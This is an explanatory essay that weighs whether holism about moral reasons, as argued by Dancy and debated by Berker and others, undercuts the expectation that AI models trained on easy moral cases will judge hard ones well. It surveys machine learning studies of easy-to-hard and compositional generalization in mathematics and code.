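# Holism about moral reasons and generalization from easy to hard moral cases

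## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Moral particularism is the view that morality does not depend on moral principles. Its best-known support is holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against an action in another, or not count at all. Philosophers have debated both views since the 1980s. AI models trained on easy problems in mathematics and programming often get better at hard ones too, but holism seems to be a reason to doubt that training on easy moral cases would improve their judgment in hard ones in the same way.

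A pupil who knows the single-digit products and the rules for placing and adding them can multiply numbers of any length, including numbers she has never multiplied before. Multiplying 347 by 26 on paper takes six of these products. One of them is 7 × 6, which is 42 in this calculation and every other. Now suppose that a woman has borrowed a book from a friend. Ordinarily, the fact that she borrowed it from him is a reason to give it back to him. Then she learns that he stole it from a library. According to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whose example this is, the borrowing now gives her no reason at all to return the book to the friend, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. If Dancy is right, what she knows about ordinary loans does not carry over to this one as 7 × 6 carries over to a longer multiplication.

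### Terms from machine learning

A *verifiable task* is one whose answers a person or a program can check reliably, such as writing a proof or writing code that has tests. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used a planning task of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* The model reads the steps of a job such as preparing a dish, how long each step takes, and which steps must come before it. It then has to give the shortest time in which someone could finish the job. In one of their training methods, a correct answer in the required format received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0.

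*Easy-to-hard generalization* is improvement on hard problems after training only on easy ones. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), for instance, a model's score on a harder set of mathematics problems rose from 45.5% to 51.2% after it trained only on grade-school word problems.

A problem has *compositional structure* when its parts and their arrangement fix its answer through a finite rule that holds across problems, as in long multiplication. The rule need not be addition. A judge who always counted the worse of two acts double, for example, would also be compositional. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model's judgment of a person who has done two things follows from its judgments of each act alone, and treats adding those judgments as only the simplest way in which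 it might. That paper is about the structure of a model's judgments, while the argument from holism is about the structure of the moral questions themselves. A model might judge by a simple rule even if the moral questions have no such rule.

### Terms from moral philosophy

A *feature* is a non-moral fact about an action or its setting, such as that the action breaks a promise. A *contributory reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an action without necessarily deciding the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a lie that saves a life. The lying counts against the act, the rescue counts for it, and the act may well be right overall. A reason's *valence* is the direction in which it counts, so here the lying has negative valence and the rescue has positive valence.

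Moral principles can be absolute or contributory. An absolute principle about promises would be that breaking one is always wrong, whatever else can be said for the act. A contributory principle would be only that breaking a promise always counts against an act. Many people who reject absolute principles accept contributory ones. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who gave the classic account in 1930, thought that a promise always gives some reason to keep it, though other duties may be weightier. Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, rejects even contributory principles.

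*Holism about reasons* is the view that any feature that is a reason in one case can be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason to keep quiet on another, and no reason either way on a third. Holists claim only that this can happen, so they may grant that some features in fact count the same way every time. The opposing view, *atomism about reasons*, is that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason in every case and always counts the same way. A hedonist who thinks that pleasure always counts for an action, pain always counts against it, and nothing else counts is an atomist.

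Holists distinguish four kinds of condition that affect whether a feature is a reason or how strong a reason it is. An *enabler* lets a feature be a reason without being a reason itself, as a receptive audience does for a joke. A *disabler* stops a feature from being a reason. An *intensifier* makes a reason stronger, as an overly sombre mood strengthens the case for a joke, and an *attenuator* makes a reason weaker.

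*Particularism* is the view that morality does not depend on moral principles, and *generalism* is the view that it does. A particularist who thinks it wrong to break a certain promise will point to the facts of that case and deny that their force comes from any principle about promises. Holism is a claim about how reasons work, not about whether morality depends on principles. Dancy and others argue from holism to particularism, but some generalists also accept holism.

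### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Hard problems in mathematics and coding are largely longer or deeper arrangements of steps found in easy ones.
2. That is why training on easy problems helps with hard ones.
3. Reasons are holistic, so a feature's role in an easy case need not be its role in a hard one.
4. If roles can change in this way, hard moral cases are not arrangements of parts that easy cases teach.

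Conclusion: success in mathematics and code is no evidence that moral judgment will carry over from easy cases to hard ones.

Easy moral cases here are roughly those on which informed people agree, and hard cases are those on which they disagree. Premises 1 and 2 come from the study of machine learning. According to them, the model does well on the hard problem because it has already practised the problem's parts. Premise 3 comes from moral philosophy, and premise 4 connects it to a claim about learning. If the explanation in premise 2 is right, and premises 3 and 4 show that morality lacks what that explanation relies on, then the model's success gives no reason to expect the same in ethics.

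Someone who accepts the conclusion can still believe that a model or student who has mastered easy moral cases will do well on hard ones, but their evidence must come from somewhere other than mathematics and code. One could also accept only a more modest conclusion, that success in those fields is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why it matters

Nobody has a verified set of answers to contested moral questions. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* contrasts ethics with other fields where answers are hard to check. A forecast about the distant future is hard to grade today, but researchers can learn something about the forecasting method by grading short-term or old forecasts. Carlsmith writes that ethics offers no such empirical feedback. People can observe where a moral consensus forms, but that doesn't settle whether the consensus is right.

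That leaves the record in settled cases. A hospital that appoints someone to its ethics committee can check how she has handled matters on which sensible people agree, but it has to hope that her skill extends to matters on which they disagree. Developers of AI models are in much the same position. Carlsmith's example is manipulation. Direct brainwashing is plainly manipulative, and a model can learn that from us, but it is far less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative, and a very capable system would have to decide many stranger cases. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, adds that AI agents will face a combinatorial explosion of possible situations, too many to cover with a list of rules. So models will have to generalize from cases their trainers have dealt with to cases their trainers have not.

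Some proposals involve a longer step, from verifiable tasks to moral questions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reports a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then trust its answers to questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan available, but objects that good reasoning in checkable fields may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas in ethics even an excellent reasoner may go wrong without the right starting intuitions. Holism would add a separate worry, that a reasoner might have sound intuitions about every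 easy case and still lack what it needs to judge the hard ones.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument joins two mostly separate literatures, and no published work appears to state all of it. The closest is *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025). It starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things are all connected in a "relatively simple web". If they are, a model can repair gaps and errors in its training data by working out what fits with the rest. Queloz illustrates this with an example from Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x, and seven true statements describe its location, such as that it is not in the first row or that it is not in the third column. If the statement about the third column is removed, a reader can still infer it from the others. Queloz then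 argues that truths about values need not be connected in this way, so it will be significantly harder for models to fill in what is missing from their data.

Queloz reaches a conclusion close to that of the numbered argument, but he relies on value pluralism, in particular the idea that truths about different values may not form a consistent and coherent whole. Holism is the claim that a single feature can count differently from case to case. A person can accept that values conflict and still reject holism. Ross, for example, held that there are several basic duties, which can conflict, but that each always counts the same way. Queloz is also concerned with gaps in a model's training data, which may involve easy questions as much as hard ones.

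Critics of particularism asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, and in 1999 Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) and trained a small network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die. He wanted to know what makes two moral cases similar, and whether contributory principles describe what such a network does. He did not ask whether progress in one field is evidence about another.

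### What compositional structure requires

According to Premise 4, hard moral cases lack a certain structure. Having that structure requires meeting three conditions, and a domain could meet some but not others.

The parts have to recur across cases, as the digit 7 recurs in countless numbers and promise-breaking in countless actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holism seems to presuppose this, since funniness can be a reason in one case and not in another only if the same funniness is present in both. Recurrence is less certain on some atomist views. When a promise gives no reason because it was made under duress, an atomist may reply that the real reason to keep a promise is the promise together with the absence of duress and of anything else that would defeat it. Reasons that include so many conditions may seldom occur twice.

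A finite rule must also determine what each part contributes in its context. From the rule of place value, a pupil can work out that the 4 in 347 contributes forty and the 4 in 439 contributes four hundred. In ethics, the corresponding rule would determine, for any feature in any setting, whether the feature is a reason, whether it counts for or against, and how strongly. Philosophers call the behaviour of reasons *codifiable* if a finite rule without exceptions can express it.

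Finally, there has to be a finite rule for combining the contributions. The philosopher Selim Berker calls the ethical counterpart the *combinatorial function*. It maps all the reasons in a case, with their valences and weights, to the verdict on each action. The function might add up the weights, or it might let some reasons block others, no matter how weighty those others are.

A little notation keeps the requirements apart. Let *K* be a case with features *f*₁ to *fₙ*, let *v*(*f*, *K*) be what feature *f* contributes in that case, and let *C* be the rule for combining contributions. Then

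verdict(*K*) = *C*(*v*(*f*₁, *K*), …, *v*(*fₙ*, *K*)).

The same features must appear in many cases, and one finite description of *v* and one of *C* must cover all the cases. For 347 × 26, *v* turns the digits 3, 4 and 7 into 300, 40 and 7, and the digits 2 and 6 into 20 and 6. *C* multiplies each part of one number by each part of the other and adds the results: 6,000 + 800 + 140 + 1,800 + 240 + 42 = 9,022.

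In this notation, premise 3 is the claim that *v*(*f*, *K*) can change, even from positive to negative, when *K* changes and *f* does not. Premise 4 is about what we can learn from easy cases. It would be true if no finite description of *v* or of *C* existed. It could also be true if both descriptions existed but we could not learn them from the easy cases. Similarly, a pupil who had only ever seen one-digit numbers might know the whole multiplication table and have no idea of place value.

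## Why does training on easy problems help with hard ones in mathematics and code?

Models trained on easy problems in mathematics and code often get better at harder ones. But the gain tends to shrink as the problems get harder, and a model trained only on single steps usually can't chain them together. Premise 2, that training on the parts of a problem explains success on the whole problem, is therefore incomplete at best. Premise 1 fits some kinds of hard problem much better than others.

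Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Developers then *fine-tune* it on worked answers, or use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes whatever led to a rewarded answer more likely. "Training on easy problems" nearly always means one of these later stages, so the model may already have been trained on hard problems and their solutions during pretraining.

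### From single steps to chains

Suppose a model has learnt two operations on strings of characters. The operation *f* deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so *f*("aab") is "ab". The operation *g* puts a hyphen after every character, so *g*("aab") is "a-a-b-". The model has never been shown *g*(*f*("aab")). To work it out, the model has to apply *f* to get "ab", then apply *g* to get "a-b-". In the opposite order, *f*(*g*("aab")) is "a-a-b-", because the hyphens separate the repeated letters and *f* has nothing to delete. The effect of *f* therefore depends on which operations came before it, even though one short description of *f* covers every case.

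If *h* reverses a string, *h*(*g*(*f*("aab"))) is "-b-a". The model only needs to learn *h* to work this out, provided it has learnt to start with the innermost operation and pass each result outwards. That rule holds at any depth, so the model doesn't have to learn each chain separately. With 25 operations there are 625 ordered pairs and 390,625 chains of four. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a learner can't study each one from scratch and has to learn the basic skills and how to combine them.

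Problems with a single operation give practice in *f* and *g* but not in passing the result of one to the other. A model could solve all of them without learning the rule for doing this.

### How errors accumulate

Longer chains also have more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a chain of *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. Over 100 steps, that probability is about 37% at 99% accuracy per step and about 90% at 99.9%. The chance of a flawless chain falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

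Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands an operation will get it wrong every time it comes up. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty called coverage shift. The earlier steps of a chain may produce intermediate results unlike anything in the single-step problems the model trained on, so its accuracy per step can be lower in the middle of a chain than it was on those problems.

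Checking makes up for much of this. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes each rejected step. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which raises success over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. Checking only the final answer can raise success by as much. If a model succeeds 37% of the time and makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. The extra attempts are useful only if a person or program can tell which one is right. In mathematics and programming, a program often can, by running the code against tests or checking each step of a formal proof.

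### The first tests

*Faith and Fate* (2023) was an early warning that success on easy problems may not extend to hard ones. Nouha Dziri and colleagues represented problems such as long multiplication as graphs of smaller computations. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, did worse as the graphs grew more complex. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models often succeeded by matching fragments of computation familiar from training instead of working through the whole procedure, an approach that is enough for small problems but not for large ones.

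Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported more encouraging results the next year in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They compared models trained on easy data with models trained on hard data, and tested both on hard data. Using seven measures of hardness, including school grade level, they found that the models trained on easy data often did as well as those trained on hard data. They also argued that collecting easy examples may be the better choice even for someone who cares only about hard problems, because labels for hard problems are more expensive and contain more mistakes. Contested moral cases are an extreme instance of this labeling problem, since people can't even agree on the labels.

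Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to judge might carry over better to harder problems. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The models had solutions and answers to learn from for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions, to judge whether each step of an easy solution was correct. They then used it to score attempts at problems of every level.

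When the solver wrote many solutions to a math problem, weighting the vote on the final answer by the reward model's scores gave better results than a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. A reward model also helped with code. It was trained only on introductory programming problems, and for each test problem it picked the program it rated highest out of 16. For the larger of two solvers, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6.0% with a single attempt to 10.7%. The share of competition-level problems rose from 1% to 3%, but there were only 100 of them, so the gain was two problems.

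The gains were smaller when Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train the solver by reinforcement learning, and most of the improvement was on easy problems. In their best series of runs, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. In another series, which started from a weaker solver, accuracy on the hard levels rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the best solver reached 34.0% over all levels, slightly ahead of the 33.0% of an earlier system that had trained on every level. This is impressive for a model that saw no answers to hard problems.

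### How far the gains reach

Studies that divide problems into "easy" and "hard" can't show how quickly the benefit fades. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used ten levels for each of six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science questions and other reasoning tasks. They measured difficulty by a method from educational testing called item response theory, with language models in the place of students. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

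1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two points above it has about an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. They then fine-tuned models on one difficulty level at a time and tested them on the others.

Kordi and colleagues found that training helped mostly with problems of about the same difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest tenth of problems did well on neighbouring levels, but their results fell off quickly from about the middle of the range. When the gap in difficulty was wide enough, training sometimes made a model worse. Results also differed between benchmarks. On grade-school word problems, the gains carried over moderately for Qwen models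 and hardly at all for Llama models. Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including that of Hase and Sun, may have overestimated the effect. However, they trained only by fine-tuning on given answers, whereas some of the better results elsewhere come from reinforcement learning. They also warn that their conclusions may not extend to fields where reliable answers are hard to get.

Another result from the same study bears directly on premise 1. If hard problems were mostly longer arrangements of easy steps, difficulty should rise with the number of steps. The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was 0.49 in grade-school word problems, but −0.08, close to zero, in the competition problems of MATH. Presumably much of what makes a competition problem hard is seeing which steps to take, so even a short solution can be very difficult to find.

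Premise 1 holds more or less by construction for many puzzles. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) defines a harder puzzle as one whose shortest solution is longer, such as a larger maze or a Sudoku with more blanks. It builds on small networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly. Earlier researchers trained such networks on small mazes, then solved larger ones by running the block for more rounds. Even here, generalization was fragile, and some networks reached a good answer but lost it when they ran for longer.

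It also matters whether difficulty is measured for people or for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings such as grade level mostly had little relation to what was hard for models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) make a case for human ratings in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. They trained simple linear predictors to estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. The predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for people on one set of competition problems, but only at 0.58 with difficulty for models on a set of word problems. Some of that gap may be due to the different problems used. Still, the argument from holism sorts moral cases by a human standard, and a case that is easy by that standard could be hard for a model.

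Lin and colleagues tested another kind of distance, using a planning task in which they measured a job's complexity by counting its steps and the links between them. They trained models on 802 jobs with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning improved results on the harder jobs, though accuracy still fell as complexity rose.

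When Lin and colleagues kept the task the same and changed how they presented it, the gains mostly vanished. They described jobs in ordinary language, as graphs, or as code, without changing the calculation required. Models trained on graphs or code did not reliably get better at problems in ordinary language. In one example, someone wants to mow the lawn. Fetching the mower takes 5 minutes, checking the petrol 5, checking the parts 15, starting the mower 5, and mowing 60. The two checks can happen at the same time, so the job takes 85 minutes, although the separate times add up to 90. A model trained only on graphs tended to add up all the times when given such a problem in words, even though the procedure it had learnt for graphs also applied.

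Adding some training on ordinary descriptions helped. A small model that trained on graphs first and descriptions second got 78% of the described problems right, compared with 70% for one that trained for the same number of steps on descriptions alone. So practice in one format can help with another, but the model first needs some experience of the new format. This is a reason to doubt that skill in mathematics or code will transfer to moral judgment on its own, since moral judgment differs from them in much more than format.

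### Learning to combine

The clearest test of premise 2 is to teach a model the parts and see whether it can do the whole. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 operations on strings, much like *f* and *g* above. They gave the operations meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess what each one did. They first taught an open model with eight billion parameters each operation separately. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer without reminding the model what the operations did. They used only some of the operations in this second stage, and tested the model on chains of the others.

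Training on single operations raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on chains of three or more. If error accumulation were the only problem, three independent steps at 90% would succeed 73% of the time, so the model had learnt the single operations but could not combine them.

Training on pairs, by contrast, raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had never been trained on either. Yuan and colleagues found that before this training the model often ignored the nesting or misread how the operations were related, whereas afterwards most of its failures were errors in single operations.

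The same pattern appears in a study by He and colleagues, who trained models to update data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. They trained one group of models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of them. Training on single operations did little for performance on sequences, while training on sequences improved, or at least preserved, performance on single operations. The difference was greatest for problems in which several lines of computation run separately and then merge. On these problems, all the models were nearly perfect at the single steps, but those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole problem. A moral verdict that depends on several considerations looks more like this kind of merger than a simple chain, so it may be harder to learn from isolated parts.

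*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These problems do not fit premise 1, because the easy problems don't include the step that solves them.

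Practice at combining has also worked on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became a quantity in the next. Models that practised on these pairs did much better on chains of three than models given the usual training on separate problems. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 69% compared with 40%, and the largest, with 30 billion, scored 78% compared with 58%.

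The shape of a problem can matter as much as its length. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and found that they could then solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements they had not seen. But the models remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)). The expression ((7 − 2) + 5) × 3 uses the same numbers and operations to reach 30 and is equally deep, but it nests to the left. The right-nested kind is probably harder because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the multiplication before it has computed what to multiply.

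Not every study finds that learning to combine operations carries over to problems that require more of them. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) showed models pairs of coloured grids and asked for a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs could use 119 basic operations, and a model succeeded if at least one of its 64 attempts worked. Models learned to combine operations only from two-operation examples that no single operation could solve. Flipping a grid both vertically and horizontally, for example, is the same as rotating it 180 degrees, so a model can solve that example in one step and learn nothing about combining. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of two-operation problems after training on examples that required both operations, and 0.6% after training on examples that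 allowed such shortcuts.

Even with good examples, the model needed examples of deeper problems to improve much on them. Adding 500 three-operation examples raised success on three-operation problems from 1.0% to 10.6%, but on four-operation problems only from 1.4% to 2.4%. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing at greater depths. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' model generalized from pairs to chains of three and four without any examples of those longer chains.

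A difference between the two tasks may explain this. Yuan and colleagues wrote the chain of operations into each question, so the model only had to carry it out. Ma and Anand's models had to discover which operations were involved, and the number of possible chains grows very fast with depth. Hard moral cases seem closer to the second task. A doctor deciding whether to break a patient's confidence has to work out which features of the situation matter and in what order to consider them.

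Premise 2 should therefore be weaker than in the original argument. Training on easy problems helps with hard ones when the easy problems require some real combining of parts and the hard ones require the same kind of combining at greater length. Training on the parts alone usually isn't enough, even in mathematics and code, where everyone agrees that the answers depend on the parts and their arrangement.

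### Is it composition, checking or pretraining?

The remaining success has three possible explanations. Easy problems may teach steps, and ways of combining them, that also work on hard problems. Most of the success may come from checking answers. Or the model may have learnt most of what it needs in pretraining, so that easy examples merely bring it out. All three can be partly true, but they have quite different consequences for a field such as ethics.

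**Composition.** The results on pairs and longer chains are the best evidence for this explanation. In another striking result, Yuan and colleagues trained a model to combine operations on strings. The model knew the basic operations of Countdown but had never practised combining them, yet after this training it solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. It seems to have learnt something general about combining operations, which it could apply as long as it already knew the operations themselves. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of familiar steps.

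If the gains come from composition, training on easy cases could still help with hard ones in ethics, despite the lack of checkable answers. Right answers to hard cases would follow from the parts and the rule for combining them, and a model could learn both from easy cases. Some of those easy cases would have to involve several considerations at once, since cases with only one would probably teach too little. But holism is also a bigger problem for this explanation than for the others, because composition requires the parts, or at least the rules that govern them, to stay the same from easy cases to hard ones.

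Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method on the same pairs of operations. The simpler method, which trained the model only on its own correct solutions, produced almost no improvement on longer chains. Both methods relied on checked answers, so the difference seems to come from reinforcement learning's continual trial and error, with a verdict on every attempt.

However, a checkable answer is of little use to a model that never gets one right. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of four string operations. When the model had no prior practice at combining operations, its accuracy stayed below 3% throughout the training budget. When it was first trained on worked examples of combined operations, it started at 40% to 48%, depending on the operations, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to between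 50% and 61%.

If training on easy problems helps with hard ones mainly because answers can be checked, ethics faces a difficulty whether or not holism is true. Even if moral reasons counted the same way in every case, a model would still lack verdicts on hard cases to learn from. One could reward it only for agreeing with informed people on easy cases, but *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In its experiments, reinforcement learning improved a model's ways of reasoning only when the practice problems were harder than those it had already learnt from. Such problems are easy to supply in arithmetic, because a program can work out the answers.

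The most promising way around this is Sun and colleagues' approach, which trains a judge on easy cases and then uses it to grade hard ones. In ethics, this would mean training a model to assess moral arguments about settled questions and then having it assess arguments about contested ones. Sun and colleagues could check that their judge was still reliable on hard problems because MATH comes with the answers, but nobody could make that check for euthanasia.

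**Pretraining.** Krishnamurthy and colleagues also provide the most direct support for this explanation. They built arithmetic problems that a model can solve by working either forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned some copies of a small model on only one of these strategies and other copies on a random mixture of both. All the copies began with about 80% accuracy on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies fine-tuned on both strategies got at least 95% right. Those fine-tuned only on the forward strategy levelled off at about 60%, and those fine-tuned only on the backward one at about 50%. Reinforcement learning had mostly trained the successful copies to choose between the two strategies according to the problem, and no new strategies appeared.

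The work of Hase and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One of their methods trained only a simple linear classifier on top of a language model. Such a classifier can hardly learn to solve hard problems from easy ones, so most of the relevant ability must already have been in the model.

Pretraining can't be the full explanation, though. Tran and colleagues' puzzle networks are not language models and have no text to draw on, yet networks of this kind can go from solving small mazes to solving larger ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes an experiment with symbols and rewriting rules in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the model before reinforcement learning rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Composition seems to explain most of the success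 in artificial tasks with invented operations, where pretraining is of little help. Pretraining probably accounts for a large share of the success on ordinary benchmarks, but nobody has measured how large.

This explanation is in one way the most hopeful for moral judgment. Models are trained on text that includes centuries of moral argument about both easy and hard cases. A few easy examples might be enough to bring out what a model has learned from that text. The model would not have to build its verdicts on hard cases out of components learned from easy ones, so holism would be no obstacle. A holist could even expect the model to have learned much about how reasons change with context, because the people who wrote the text were sensitive to those changes.

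On this explanation, training on easy problems can only bring out what a model already learned in pretraining. Mathematical text contains many correct solutions to hard problems, and a checker can sort them from the incorrect ones. Text about contested moral questions contains incompatible answers, and easy examples may not determine which of them a model adopts. If pretraining explains most of the success in mathematics, that success is therefore poor evidence about ethics, whether or not holism is true. The argument from holism depends instead on the composition explanation, and on reasons changing in the way premise 3 describes.

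## What does holism about reasons claim, and how good is the case for it?

Premise 3 depends on holism about reasons. There is a good case that many everyday features, such as being enjoyable or keeping a promise, change their roles, but a much weaker case that every feature can.

### Dancy's thesis

In 2000 Dancy summed up his view in two claims, which Berker (2007) quotes and examines in *Particular Reasons*. The first is holism, the claim that a reason in one situation may "alter or lose its polarity" (its valence) in another. The second, which is not part of holism, is that the combined effect of several reasons "is not necessarily determinable in any simply additive way". A person could accept either claim without the other. She might think, for instance, that promises sometimes lose their force but that whatever reasons remain simply add up.

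As Berker points out, that claim covers every non-moral feature that can be a reason. One clear example of a feature changing its role is enough to refute atomism. But no list of examples can prove holism, because a feature not on the list might count the same way in every case.

### The examples

In the case of the borrowed book, an atomist could say that the borrower still has a weak reason to return it to the friend who stole it, but that the library's claim outweighs this reason. An outweighed reason, unlike an absent one, usually still has some effect. A woman who misses lunch with a friend because she is taking a child to hospital does the right thing, but she still owes the friend an explanation. The borrower who takes the book to the library doesn't seem to owe the thief anything similar. This favours Dancy, although the effect of a very weak reason might be too small to notice.

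Pleasure in cruelty is a bolder example, because Dancy thinks the reason here changes direction. If an action would be enjoyable, that is normally a reason to do it. But in Berker's version of the example, Tyler tortures a cat for fun, and his pleasure seems to make what he does worse. If pleasure always counted in favour of an action, the case against the torture would weaken as Tyler enjoyed it more. Hedonistic utilitarians accept this. In a course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), Berker describes how they might explain away the opposite intuition. They could say that enjoying cruelty reflects badly on a person, and that we may mistake this for something bad about the action. He thinks replies of this kind are plausible for only a few of Dancy's examples.

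In a subtler case, you are thinking of doing something for a friend, and the friendship is part of what would make it good. If the two of you were not friends, doing it might be even better, because you would be doing it for someone with less claim on you. Say that the friendship contributes 2 and the friend's need contributes 3, for a total of 5, while the same need in a stranger would contribute 7. Removing the friendship then raises the total from 5 to 7, even though the friendship counted in favour. Comparing the two totals would give the friendship's contribution as −2 instead of +2.

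Berker notes that Dancy's reading of this example is controversial. An atomist could say that generosity to a stranger is a further reason, which is absent when you help a friend. Either way, comparing two similar cases can mislead us about whether a reason counts for or against an act. This matters for any learner whose only evidence is verdicts on whole cases.

### Reasons and their background conditions

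The funny remark shows how the holist's categories work together. Suppose a dinner guest thinks of something funny to say. An appreciative audience enables the remark's funniness to be a reason for saying it, with a weight of, say, 4. Too sombre a mood might intensify the reason to 8, while the guest's having made jokes all evening might attenuate it to 2. If the remark would also be offensive, its funniness might count for nothing, in which case the offensiveness is a disabler.

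The reason might even change direction. If someone at the table has just had abdominal surgery and it hurts her to laugh, the funnier the remark is, the stronger the case for keeping quiet. The obvious atomist reply is that the pain counts against the remark, and the funniness matters only because it would cause pain. Many atomists generalize this reply, according to Tsu (2023) in *What Doesn’t Kill Primary Reason Atomism Will Only Make It Stronger*. They grant that many features change roles but say that these features are only secondary reasons, and that the primary reasons behind them stay the same.

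The reply works well for the joke but less well for the forced promise, another of Dancy's examples. Suppose a man threatens Ann until she promises to give him her savings. According to Dancy, her promise gives her no reason to hand them over, because she made it under duress. Promises have no obvious usual effect, like the pain in the joke case, that is missing here.

A holist says that Ann's promise is the same feature that gives people reasons in ordinary cases, and that the threat stops it from doing so. This account has to distinguish a reason from its background conditions. If the absence of threats were part of the reason, the reason would be a *freely given* promise. Ann never gave one, so her case would contain no reason that had lost its force.

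Dancy defends the distinction in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by pointing out that the promise counts in favour of doing what one promised, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to count. This fits how people ordinarily explain their actions. Someone who helps a neighbour move house may say that she promised to, but she would hardly add, as a further reason, that nobody had threatened her.

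Other philosophers doubt the distinction between reasons, enablers, disablers and the rest. Hooker thinks it is unnecessary. Tsu (2018), in *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness*, argues that one can't separate a reason from the context that enables it while still treating it as a reason. If so, Dancy's version of holism fails. That would not show that atomism is true, and Tsu thinks some forms of atomism may fail for the same reason.

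### Can the complete reason stay the same?

Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have all defended some version of the view that the conditions are part of the reason. On this view, the complete reason to keep a promise includes the absence of duress, so Ann's case is not an exception.

Garrett Cullity sets out the main arguments for this view in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). One is that a fact can be a reason for an action only if it is enough to make it true that there is a reason for the action. That something would be enjoyable isn't enough, because sadistic enjoyment gives no reason. A full statement of the reason must therefore specify the right kind of enjoyment. Raz argues from the idea that nothing about value is arbitrary. If enjoyment is a reason in one case but not in another, something must explain the difference,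 and whatever affects how good an action is should be among the reasons for or against it.

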